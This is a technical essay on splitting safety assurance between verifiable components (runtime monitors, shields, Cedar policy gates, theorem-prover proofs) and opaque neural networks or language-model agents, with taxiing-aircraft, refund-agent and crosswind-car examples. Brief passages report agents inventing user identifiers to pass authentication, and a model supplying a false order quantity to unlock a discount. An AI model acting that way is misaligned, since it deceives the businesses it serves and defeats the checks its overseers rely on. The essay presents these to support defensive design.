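# Dividing safety responsibility between interpretable models and opaque learned components

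## Transparent and opaque parts, and what a safety guarantee says

Many AI systems that act in the world combine ordinary software with a learned component. The software may be a planner, a rule engine or a proof checker, and its behaviour follows from code that an engineer can read. The learned component is usually a neural network, and its behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers include the network because it can do tasks for which hand-written rules tend to be brittle, such as finding a centreline in a photograph or working out what an annoyed customer wants. They include rules because rules can enforce a spending limit every time, which no network does reliably.

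The readable component is called the transparent part, the learned component is called the opaque part, and the data that pass between them form the interface. The learned component is opaque because engineers cannot work out from its network's weights what it will do with the next image, even though they can inspect every weight. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give three reasons for this difficulty. Networks are very large, their developers train them from labelled examples without formal requirements, and they are sensitive to small changes in the surroundings, such as a shift in the light.

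### Three kinds of hybrid system

In some systems, a learned controller operates the vehicle while a monitor, a program that tracks the running system, detects when it is about to break a rule. A fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to check in full, then takes over and brakes the car or holds the drone in a hover. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. A shield is a milder intervention that filters out unsafe actions and lets the learned controller choose among the rest.

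A neurosymbolic system, as defined here, uses a neural network to label its input and explicit rules to reason over the labels. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, cite the drone system NeuroSymLand, which converts the output of its perception networks into a structured scene description with probabilities attached, before symbolic reasoning influences where the drone lands.

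Finally, a language model can write something that a verifier accepts or rejects. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, in which a network proposes steps and Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker, verifies whether the proof is valid. When a checker rejects a candidate, the model can use the error report to try again. The candidate can also be something other than a proof, such as a payment request.

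| Kind of system | Data flow, with the interface in bold |
|---|---|
| Learned controller with monitor | sensors → learned controller → **proposed action** → monitor → motors and brakes, or fallback controller → motors and brakes |
| Neurosymbolic system | sensors → network → **concept labels** → rules → action |
| Language model with verifier | request → language model → **formal statement or tool call** → verifier → result; after a rejection, reason → language model |

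The monitored controller often has a second interface that the table omits. The monitor needs the vehicle's position as an input, and in many designs another network supplies it.

The borders between these kinds are soft, and Chiatti and colleagues instead place systems on four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL). The assurance scale matters most for dividing safety duties. Networks at one end were trained without any stated requirement, so someone has to validate them from outside. Further along, training penalises rule violations, or a final layer assigns zero probability to forbidden outputs. At the far end, the architecture itself makes violations impossible. Chiatti and colleagues also note that a mathematician can give AlphaProof a new lemma, but AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes one of its own. Its proof can still be checked, although the search that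 produced it is opaque. The four scales have no metrics yet, and two engineers could reasonably place the same system at different points.

### Two running examples

The first example is an aircraft that taxis by camera. From each image, a network estimates the cross-track error (the distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues model this loop as sensor, perception, controller and dynamics. They separate the aircraft's actual state from its estimated state, and the controller receives only the estimate. The design is therefore of the kind in which a network supplies estimates and a conventional program chooses the action. If a monitor checks the network's estimates,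 the design also has a feature of the monitored kind.

The second example, from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, is an online retailer's customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The language model can only request tool calls and cannot move money itself. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against policies written in Cedar, a small language for access rules, and refuses any request that no policy permits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) gives 3 March as the product's general release date.

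*LedgerAgent* (2026) follows one refund through a similar gate. The agent tries to return a delivered order and send the money to a credit card, although the retailer's policy allows only the original payment method or an existing gift card. The gate blocks the call before it executes and returns the reason to the model. The model explains the policy, the customer accepts a refund to the gift card that paid for the order, and the corrected call goes through. Such interventions may be common. In *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a refund agent handling 200 simulated requests attempted 847 actions. Its policy layer allowed 423, denied 312 and passed 112 to a person, so it stopped or diverted half of the attempts. The workload was artificial, so these proportions may not hold for real customers.

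### What a proof is about

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the refund agent, it might be a maximum amount and a list of permitted recipients. For vehicles, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a "reach-avoid" specification, which requires that, from every starting state, the system enters a goal region at some step and does not enter an unsafe region at any step. Avoidance alone would be too weak for many purposes, since an aircraft that never moves satisfies it.

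A proof also needs a world model, the mathematical description of the system's surroundings on which it relies. (Machine-learning researchers often reserve the term for a network that predicts observations. Here it covers any such description, learned or written by hand.) Akinwande and colleagues write one step of the loop as

next state = s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)) + ε)·δ

where s is the present state, F the vehicle's own motion, ε a disturbance and δ the length of the time step. The camera h produces an image from the state and from conditions ξ such as lighting and weather. The network u maps that image to an action, and B translates the action into motion. The difficulty lies in h, because nobody has a formula for what a camera will record. Akinwande and colleagues therefore substitute a generative network that renders an image from the state and a few physical quantities, each confined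 to an interval. What the verifier analyses is a vehicle looking at rendered images.

They state that the resulting guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that this substitute is faithful. Their renderer also learned from simulated camera images, so the proof is one step further removed from the real system. They tested the fidelity of the images for both taxiing and emergency braking but ran their verification procedure only on braking. With colour images, the procedure resolved just over 80% of the state space.

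Some cases remain unresolved because of how sound verifiers work. A verifier is sound if it never declares a system safe when some behaviour that the world model allows would violate the specification. Sound verifiers usually achieve this by over-approximation. They compute a set that contains every reachable state, and normally some unreachable ones, then check that the set contains no unsafe state. If it does contain one, the verifier cannot determine whether the vehicle would ever reach that state, and it returns no verdict. Soundness does not guarantee that the world model resembles the taxiway, which is why Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that requires a specification, a world model and a verifier together, needs all three to be good.

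### Who supplies the assumptions

A guarantee, then, is always conditional: if these assumptions hold, this property holds. Păsăreanu and colleagues use the notation ⟨A, M, P⟩, which is true when any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. For the aircraft, let M₁ be the controller and the dynamics, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the requirement to stay on the taxiway. The argument runs:

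⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

Here "true" means "under no assumption", and ∥ joins the components into one system. Established tools can check that the transparent parts, the controller and dynamics, keep the aircraft on the taxiway under A. A proof for the whole system also requires showing that the opaque parts, the camera and network, always satisfy A. Păsăreanu and colleagues regard a formal proof of that as infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the sensor and the outside conditions precisely. They propose monitoring the network's outputs against A during operation instead.

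A contract makes this dependence explicit by stating what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must deliver when those assumptions hold. A contract for the taxiing network could assume a clean lens and daylight, and require estimates within a metre of the true value. Writing a contract does not prove that the network meets it, and Zheng and colleagues warn against reading such contracts as formal guarantees in their own right.

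*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) states a theorem with explicit assumptions. Suppose a shield permits an action only if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, given the best possible steering afterwards, is at most λ. Then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The theorem assumes that the aircraft starts safe, never gets stuck in a state where the shield permits nothing, and perceives its position perfectly. Even under these assumptions, the bound can be loose. For λ = 0.001 and 100 steps, it is about 9.5%. Engineers can examine the starting state and the stuck states before deployment, but perfect perception depends on the network, and no real network provides it.

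One remedy is to assume bounded perception error instead of perfect perception, as *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) does. It counts a cross-track error of 10 or more as leaving the runway. From the chosen starting state, the proof holds with error bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the network's errors. The proof does not cover the other 0.32%, but an error outside the bounds may well do no harm, so 0.32% is not a crash rate.

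When an assumption fails, the result can be a leak, which is a real-world safety failure that occurs even though the transparent part worked exactly as specified. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the scene graph, the structured list of objects and relations that a network passes to the planner. The planner may reason correctly from the scene graph but still plan as if the pedestrian were not there.

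The retailer's agent can fail in the same way. One of AWS's sample policies grants a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the quantity in its tool call. As AWS points out, the gateway will reject an impermissible value every time, but it will accept a false value within the permitted range. If a platinum customer orders 40 items and the model writes 60, the customer gets the discount unless the discount tool looks up the order independently.

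### Readable, verifiable and correct

A readable rule can still be unsafe. A rule is readable if a person can follow it, verifiable if a tool can prove things about it, and correct if it captures what its owners need. Even a rule of a few lines of code can have one of these properties and lack another.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* requires that only a user named John can process refunds with a refund tool, and that refunds be $500 or less. But its example policy only permits amounts below $500. Anyone can read the policy, and the gateway will enforce it without exception, so John will be denied a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless, but the opposite error, allowing a refund of exactly $500 when the rule was meant to allow only smaller ones, would pay out money that should have been withheld.

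Automated analysis catches many errors, but only of certain kinds. Cedar's analyser translates policies into mathematical formulas and can show, for instance, that a refund policy requiring a customer to be both gold and platinum will never permit anything. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In another AWS example, an editor adds a condition to the exception that withholds bulk discounts from limited-edition products, so that the exception applies only to orders above 200 items. This narrows the exception, so an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old policy blocked, even though the edit looks stricter. The analyser reports that the new policy is more permissive, but it cannot determine whether the retailer intended this. Checks for contradictions, conflicts and blanket permissions would not flag John's missing dollar either, because a limit of "below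 500" is consistent. To find such errors, somebody has to compare the rule with the requirement.

The code that runs can also differ from the rule that engineers verified. *Intent-Driven Computing* reports that ordinary unit tests missed an early mismatch between its formal specification and the implementation. A later comparison of the two on more than 70,000 random inputs found no disagreement.

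### Proposals to divide authority

Two proposals from late 2026 would build the division into the architecture by limiting what learned components may decide. Zheng and colleagues call theirs the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, a foundation model being a large general-purpose model such as a language model. It has three pillars, covering how engineers construct, test and verify the system, above a runtime layer with a monitor, a shield and a fallback controller. The Stack separates capability from authority, so the learned controller may propose any action but has the authority to act only while the monitored conditions hold. Zheng and colleagues also distinguish the kinds of evidence that support each part. Engineers may prove a monitor's logic, but the threshold at which it intervenes often comes from testing, and they do not count such a threshold as a formal guarantee. The Stack is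 a research agenda, and for now it is useful mostly for keeping track of which evidence supports each part.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a more developed system, a platform from the company MSBAI for engineering simulation, satellite tracking and similar work. Learned models propose and rank options, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits, and a validated reference, such as a fluid-dynamics solver, makes the final decision. Language models translate the user's request into a typed internal format and make no consequential decisions.

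Their evidence for the rules engine is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. Across 312 surfaces, removing the symbolic constraints lowered a measure of how well simulation grids capture the thin layer of air along an aircraft's surface from 98% to 85%. Removing one of the learned components lowered it by 23 points, and removing another lowered it by 18. The experiment used an earlier grid generator and measured grid quality rather than accident prevention. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that they have applied the principle unevenly. In simulated teams of aircraft, the controller manages the distance between planes through a penalty it tries to keep low, and no verified constraint enforces that distance. For nuclear reactors, the gate that would block a dangerous command exists only as a design.

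## Sorting safety requirements by what a transparent part can enforce

A requirements document for the retailer's agent might include both a refund limit and a demand for truthful answers, but a gate that blocks tool calls is suited to enforcing only the limit. Whoever divides the safety duties needs a way to sort these requirements before designing anything. Much of the theory for sorting them comes from research on concurrent programs and computer security, and some of it is forty years old.

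### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ, and β for any continuation. Then P is a safety property if

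σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

"No refund exceeds $500" is a safety property. Once the agent pays out $600, the run has broken the rule, even if the retailer later recovers the money.

A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. However badly a run has gone so far, it can still turn out well:

for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

The requirement that every approved refund eventually reaches the customer is a liveness property. No finite record can prove that it was violated, because even after a year of waiting, the money could still arrive.

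Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain all runs except those that are in S but not in P. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property because every finite run has a continuation in L. If some finite run had none, all its continuations would be in S but not in P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. This is impossible because S is the smallest.

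The theorem lets a designer split a mixed requirement into a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the reach-avoid specification for vehicles separates into "never enter the unsafe region" (safety) and "eventually enter the goal region" (liveness). The technical sense of "safety" differs from the everyday one. "The brakes eventually engage" is a liveness property, even though lives may depend on it. Engineers would normally write "the brakes engage within half a second", which is a safety property because a failure can be observed once half a second has passed.

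### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that receive each step just before a program executes it and can only let it pass or stop the program. Such a monitor can use only the steps so far in the current run, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that, with these limits, a monitor can enforce only safety properties. In one of his examples, a policy forbids a seller who has received payment from doing anything except delivering the service. A monitor can enforce this policy, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop without delivering.

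Some policies concern how different runs compare. Whether a secret influences a program's output depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. Similarly, checking that a customer's name does not affect a refund decision would require the conversation that the agent would have had with the same customer under another name.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress and insert actions as well as stop the program. A monitor must be sound, meaning that everything it lets through satisfies the property, and transparent, meaning that it leaves already valid runs unchanged. An edit automaton can hold back a program's actions, let the program continue as if they had taken effect, and release them once the whole sequence is valid, much as a database handles a transaction.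 This technique enforces every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

A monitor can delay an action until it has enough information to judge it, but only if the action can wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email until it has seen the reply. The same problem arises with refunds and steering commands. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out the consequence for language-model agents that use tools. A gate that decides before each irreversible action can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property and the gate remembers enough to recognise permissible histories. The result also assumes that the facts the gate consults are correct.

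Ray's counterexample is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation came, but a gate on real payments has to decide before then. It cannot retract a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment obstructs an agent that was about to confirm. Letting the gate replace a proposed action with another one does not increase the range of policies it can enforce, though it may make the gate less obstructive. A retailer with this requirement would do better to change the tool so that a single call both pays and confirms.

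### Four tests for a requirement

These results, together with some from control theory, give four tests for a safety requirement: whether someone can state it precisely, whether a violation can be observed at the interface, whether the monitor can intervene, and whether there is still time to recover.

Precision is often the hardest to achieve. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a US workshop series, describes the lack of unambiguous requirements as a significant bottleneck for verification. A rule can also look precise when its terms leave gaps. Schneider's "no message after reading a file" protects a system only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message. For the refund agent, a cap on refunds offers little protection if the agent can also hand out store credit, replacement goods and discount codes. Other terms are hard to define at all. One of Ray's example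 policies forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. The list of recipients is easy to check, but deciding whether an email contains personal information requires a fallible judge.

What a gate can observe depends on what crosses the interface. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) shows that if two situations produce the same observations but require different decisions, no gate on learned proposals can determine at runtime which situation holds. Designers can accept some errors, exclude one of the situations in advance, or restrict the system to actions that are acceptable in both. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with one call in each pair prompted by the user and the other by untrusted text returned by a tool. A gate that receives only the call can therefore do no better than chance at distinguishing them. A field can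 also be present but false. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that get past authentication checks by inventing user identifiers. Taking the identity from a signed login token, as AWS does, prevents this.

The test of intervention rests on a distinction from Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

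- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins, even though it could not prevent the failure.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor that can only stop the system cannot enforce this, because it cannot stop the clock.

Schneider had already noticed this problem with deadlines. Stopping a program can enforce a maximum wait counted in program steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps, but not one measured in seconds, because time keeps passing. Turning a liveness property into a deadline in seconds therefore helps a monitor only if the monitor can perform the required action itself. For example, a monitor with its own connection to the brakes can meet a half-second braking deadline. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that combine software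 with physical motion, and classifies a property as non-enforceable if no corrective action is available at the critical moment.

A monitor can take a corrective action too late for it to work. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) defines the losing set as the states from which the available actions can no longer keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor has to act before the system enters that set, which may be well before anything visibly goes wrong.

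Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. It is moving at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees, and its monitor needs one second to react before braking at 1 m/s². The aircraft covers 5 metres during the delay and 12.5 metres while braking, which takes it 17.5 × sin 10° ≈ 3 metres sideways. The monitor must therefore intervene before the cross-track error reaches 7 metres. At 10 m/s, the aircraft needs 60 metres to stop and drifts 10.4 metres sideways, so braking alone can't keep it within the limit even if the aircraft is on the centreline when the monitor intervenes. A monitor that can also steer might be able to keep it within the limit at that speed.

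Engineers may also be able to compute only part of the losing set. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* warns that a step that passes the resulting check can still lead to a violation later.

The refund gate has an easier task because a refused call leaves the world as it was, whereas a moving aircraft has no such neutral option. Ray's theorem relies on this property, that blocking an action never breaks a safety policy by itself. But a gate that checks one call at a time can still miss harm that builds up. For example, a limit of $500 per refund allows ten refunds of $490. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that runtime monitors for agents guarantee safety only for a single step or a short horizon, and that no current system reliably connects safe actions to safe tasks at scale.

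The table applies the tests to ten requirements. A dash means that an earlier test has already settled the matter.

| Requirement | Precise? | Observable at the interface? | Can the monitor intervene? | In time? | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $500 | Yes | Yes, in the tool call | Yes | Yes | Gate |
| Refunds to one customer stay under a daily cap | Yes | Yes, with a running total, a trusted clock and a signed identity | Yes | Yes | Gate |
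| Bulk discounts go only to orders of at least 50 items | Yes | Only if the gate or the tool looks up the order | Yes | Yes | Gate and order database |
| Every approved refund eventually arrives | Yes | No, it could always arrive later | – | – | Payment process, with a deadline and an alarm |
| The agent's answers about returns are true | Partly | No, the text does not show whether it is true | – | – | Language model |
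| A refusal is helpful to the customer | No | – | – | – | Language model, with people judging samples |
| The commanded taxi speed stays under the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, by capping the command | Yes | Monitor |
| The aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline | Yes | Only through the network's estimate | Yes, by braking or steering | If it acts early enough | Monitor and network together |
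| The network recognises every obstacle | Partly | No, a missed obstacle produces no data | – | – | Network, or a separate sensor |
| The aircraft reaches its stand within ten minutes | Yes | Yes | No, it cannot stop the clock or clear traffic | – | Route planner and ground control |

Neither part can meet the centreline requirement alone. If the network's estimate can be wrong by up to a metre, the monitor in the example has to brake at 6 metres instead of 7, and the network's developers have to keep the error within that limit.

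When a transparent part cannot enforce a requirement, it may be able to enforce a stricter one. Schneider observes that a monitor which enforces a stricter policy also enforces every policy that follows from it, but blocks some legitimate behaviour. In the extreme case, the monitor forbids everything. To keep answers truthful, the retailer could let the agent send only passages copied word for word from the approved returns policy. A gate can check this rule, which would prevent invented policies but not irrelevant quotations. A customer with an unusual question would get no useful answer. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much damage false answers do.

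### Whether to split at all

If a requirement passes the four tests, a transparent part could enforce it, but someone still has to pay to build that part. Some developers would rather train a single network to turn camera input into control commands and judge the whole system by its record.

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for a split in constraint problems such as scheduling and Sudoku. They recommend explicit symbolic checking when the constraints are hard and specifiable, checking a solution takes much less computation than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Requiring constraints to be specifiable is the same as the precision test. The last two conditions are new and determine whether enforcement is worthwhile.

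Their main evidence comes from Sudoku, where researchers can make puzzles harder without changing the rules. SATNet, a network trained with a softened version of logical constraints, solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, the range it had trained on. It solved 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits. AKOrN, the leading purely neural solver in their comparison, failed on about 10.5% of these harder puzzles, even when it made 4,096 attempts at each and chose an answer by voting. NeurASP uses a network only to recognise the digits in an image, and a logic solver then solves the puzzle. Its answers violated no constraints, given the digits as the network read them.

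NeurASP's perfect score follows from its design, since a sound solver cannot return a grid that breaks the rules. But if the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the solver may return a valid solution to the wrong puzzle. The timings also weaken Sudoku as an argument for pairing a learned proposer with a checker. Kong and colleagues report that a conventional program solves the hardest puzzles in about 42 microseconds, while a network takes about 10 milliseconds to propose an answer. If the digits are already machine-readable, the network is unnecessary. Delivery routing with time windows is a better example. One learned planner produced infeasible routes 38.22% of the time, and a later method that refined its routes over up to ten steps reduced this to 0.03%.

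Kong and colleagues consider the prospect of larger networks the strongest objection to their position. Part of their reply is that GPT-5 solved only 33% of a hard Sudoku set, but that is little evidence about the models of late 2026. Their more durable reply is that accuracy is measured over many outputs and cannot certify a single one, as a check can. Even with 99.9% accuracy, a user cannot tell which answers are wrong. They would give up their thesis if a purely neural system, without a solver or built-in constraints, kept violations below 1% on a preregistered test with shifted difficulty. That result would undermine their empirical claim but not their argument about certifying individual outputs. A retailer, for example, would hardly accept a 1% violation rate on its refund cap when it could prevent every violation by comparing two numbers.

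One argument against splitting is that the interface loses information. A network that must summarise a scene as a list of labelled objects discards whatever the labels omit, and the planner cannot recover it. A single network from camera to steering can use the whole image. Another argument is that a split covers only the failures that somebody thought of. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious recent crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis. The crash that was most clearly the company's fault happened because a wheel came off. No division of duties between learned and rule-based software would have covered that failure, but crash statistics include such failures whether or not anyone anticipated them.

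Such statistics are stronger evidence the more miles they cover. Suppose a fleet has the same small probability p of a serious crash on every mile, independently of the other miles. The probability of n miles without a serious crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After n miles without a serious crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

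In Atlanta, for example, Waymo reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers over the same distance, in a statement quoted by CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Waymo gives the distance as 5.379 million miles through March 2026. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3/1.2 = 2.5 times the human one. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance (e^(−1.2)) of having no such crashes. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers would take about 13.4 million miles without one.

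Across all its cities, Waymo has much stronger evidence. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Its figures through March show 47 fewer serious crashes, a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. A 95% interval for a count of three extends to about nine crashes, still less than a fifth of the human benchmark. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, estimates that the company's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a lower rate than that of human drivers.

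This is good evidence that the whole system is safer than human drivers on the roads where it operates. Quartz (2026) notes that those are all urban roads the company mapped beforehand, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without an event that human drivers cause once in 100 million miles to show that it does no worse. The calculation assumes that p stays constant, but a software update can change it. Waymo describes the data as retrospective and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its system is ready.

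Whole-system statistics are easier to collect for the refund agent, but they are weaker evidence. Three thousand requests without an improper refund would bound the failure rate at 0.1%, and a large retailer might handle that many in a day. But that bound holds only if future customers resemble past ones, whereas a gate that enforces the refund cap works regardless of who is asking. Once somebody finds a sentence that persuades the model to pay, other people will copy it, and the old record will no longer predict the failure rate.

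*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* uses its main theorem to derive a rule for managing changes that keeps the learned generator outside the safety case. If the retailer replaces its language model, the argument for the refund cap therefore still holds, but the retailer has to collect new evidence that the agent's answers are true. This is a strong reason to split the system when a requirement passes all four tests. It does not help with recognising obstacles, where developers have to rely on statistical evidence either way.

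## Writing a contract for the network and proving the system from it

For some learned components, developers can get stronger evidence than a good record. If a network takes a few measured quantities and returns a steering command or a dose, a tool can sometimes prove that the network meets its contract for every input in a stated range. Engineers can then use the contract alone to prove that the whole system is safe, without looking inside the network.

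Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, call this approach compositional. They write the system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the software around it and W the world model. To show that the system has a safety property Φ, they look for a contract ψ and prove two statements:

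ψ(N)

for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

The network proof shows that this network meets the contract. The system proof holds for every function that meets the contract, including any later network that does. Păsăreanu and colleagues' rule for the taxiing aircraft has the same form, but they considered the network proof infeasible because their network takes camera images as input. Such a proof is feasible for a network whose input is two numbers.

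### The crosswind car

A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step, a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road. A small network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and returns u, a change in the car's sideways velocity. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The safety property is that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

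Let p be the car's position, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed, s the sensor reading, e the sensor error and d the shift in the wind. The world model is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + dₜ₊₁
pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ + wₜ₊₁
sₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₁
vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + uₜ₊₁, where uₜ₊₁ = N(sₜ₊₁, sₜ)

and the contract for the network is

|u + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 whenever |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25

The expression 2x₀ − x₁ equals x₀ + (x₀ − x₁), which is where the car would be next if it repeated its last movement. The contract therefore requires the network to cancel this predicted position to within 1.25 metres. The network never receives the wind speed, but the car's last movement includes the wind's effect.

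To prove the system safe, rearrange the position equation for the previous step to get vₜ₋₁ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁ − wₜ. The current velocity is this plus uₜ. Substituting it into the equation for the next position gives

pₜ₊₁ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + uₜ + dₜ₊₁

The network works from readings, not true positions, so replace each p on the right with s − e:

pₜ₊₁ = (uₜ + 2sₜ − sₜ₋₁) − 2eₜ + eₜ₋₁ + dₜ₊₁

The contract keeps the bracket below 1.25. The sensor errors contribute at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind at most 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so it is still on the road, which ends at 3 metres.

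This bound also ensures that the contract continues to apply. If the last two positions are within 3 metres, both readings are within 3.25 metres, so the contract applies and the next position is also within 3 metres. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road in still air is at most 1 metre off after one step, and by induction it stays on the road forever. Automatic tools that compute the reachable states of the network and vehicle together rarely get beyond a few hundred steps, according to Daggitt and colleagues.

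The sum can be read as an error budget:

network tolerance + 3 × sensor error + wind shift ≤ 3

If the manufacturer switches to a cheaper sensor with an error of up to 0.35 metres, the sensor uses 1.05 of the budget. The network's tolerance must then shrink to 0.95, and the contract must cover readings up to 3.35. The old network proof is no longer enough, because it allowed a larger error over a smaller range. The developers have to run the verifier again and may have to retrain the network. Each 0.1 metres of sensor error reduces the network's tolerance by 0.3 metres, so a better sensor may be cheaper than a better network. A sensor error of two thirds of a metre leaves no tolerance, and the argument fails for any network.

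In this toy example, the formula u = x₁ − 2x₀ would meet the contract perfectly without a network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Vehicle* that a real controller would also have to reach waypoints and avoid obstacles. The tolerance leaves a network some freedom to do this. The world model also sets no limit on the car's sideways velocity, and the contract allows a command to change that velocity by almost 11 metres per step, which no real car could carry out.

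### Joining the proofs

Daggitt and colleagues write the system proof in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof a person writes. Such provers handle induction and physics well but are poorly suited to neural networks. As of the 2024 paper, the largest network verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons. For the network proof, they use Marabou, an automatic solver specialised in neural networks. It can search all inputs in a range for a violation of the contract, but it cannot reason about a car's behaviour over unlimited time.

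An earlier project by Teuber and colleagues used the same division but joined its two results with pen and paper. This manual step is a weak point because the tools describe the contract in different languages. The theorem prover's version is in metres, but the car's network takes inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. The software computes (x + 4)/8 for each reading x, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625 in Marabou's query. Daggitt and colleagues call the missing link between the two descriptions the embedding gap.

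Suppose the car's software uses (x + 5)/10 instead. A reading of 3.25 then enters the network as 0.825, which represented 2.6 metres when Marabou checked the network. If both readings are 3.25, the network proof guarantees that u + 2.6 is below 1.25, so u + 3.25 can reach almost 1.9. Each proof is still correct, but the proofs apply to different controllers, so together they no longer establish that the car is safe.

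Vehicle, a tool by Daggitt and colleagues, lets engineers write the contract once, in physical units, along with the scaling. It translates both into a penalty for training the network, a set of queries for Marabou and a statement for the theorem prover. Training with the penalty brings the network closer to satisfying the contract but doesn't guarantee that it will, so engineers still have to verify it. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into physical units.

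Vehicle also records a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file that Marabou checked. If somebody retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the system proof fails until Marabou has checked the new file. Daggitt and colleagues have connected Vehicle to four theorem provers, but only Agda and Rocq check the fingerprint. Users of the other two, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, have to keep track of the network file themselves.

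The theorem prover accepts the network's contract as an axiom, so anyone relying on the result must also trust Marabou and Vehicle. Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace this trust with certificates that the theorem prover can check. The proofs also treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. Since the crosswind budget has no margin, a cautious engineer would verify the network to a tolerance of, say, 1.24 and leave 0.01 for rounding.

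### A proof for a dosing device

Daggitt and colleagues also apply the method to a simulated device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a critical value over any number of doses.

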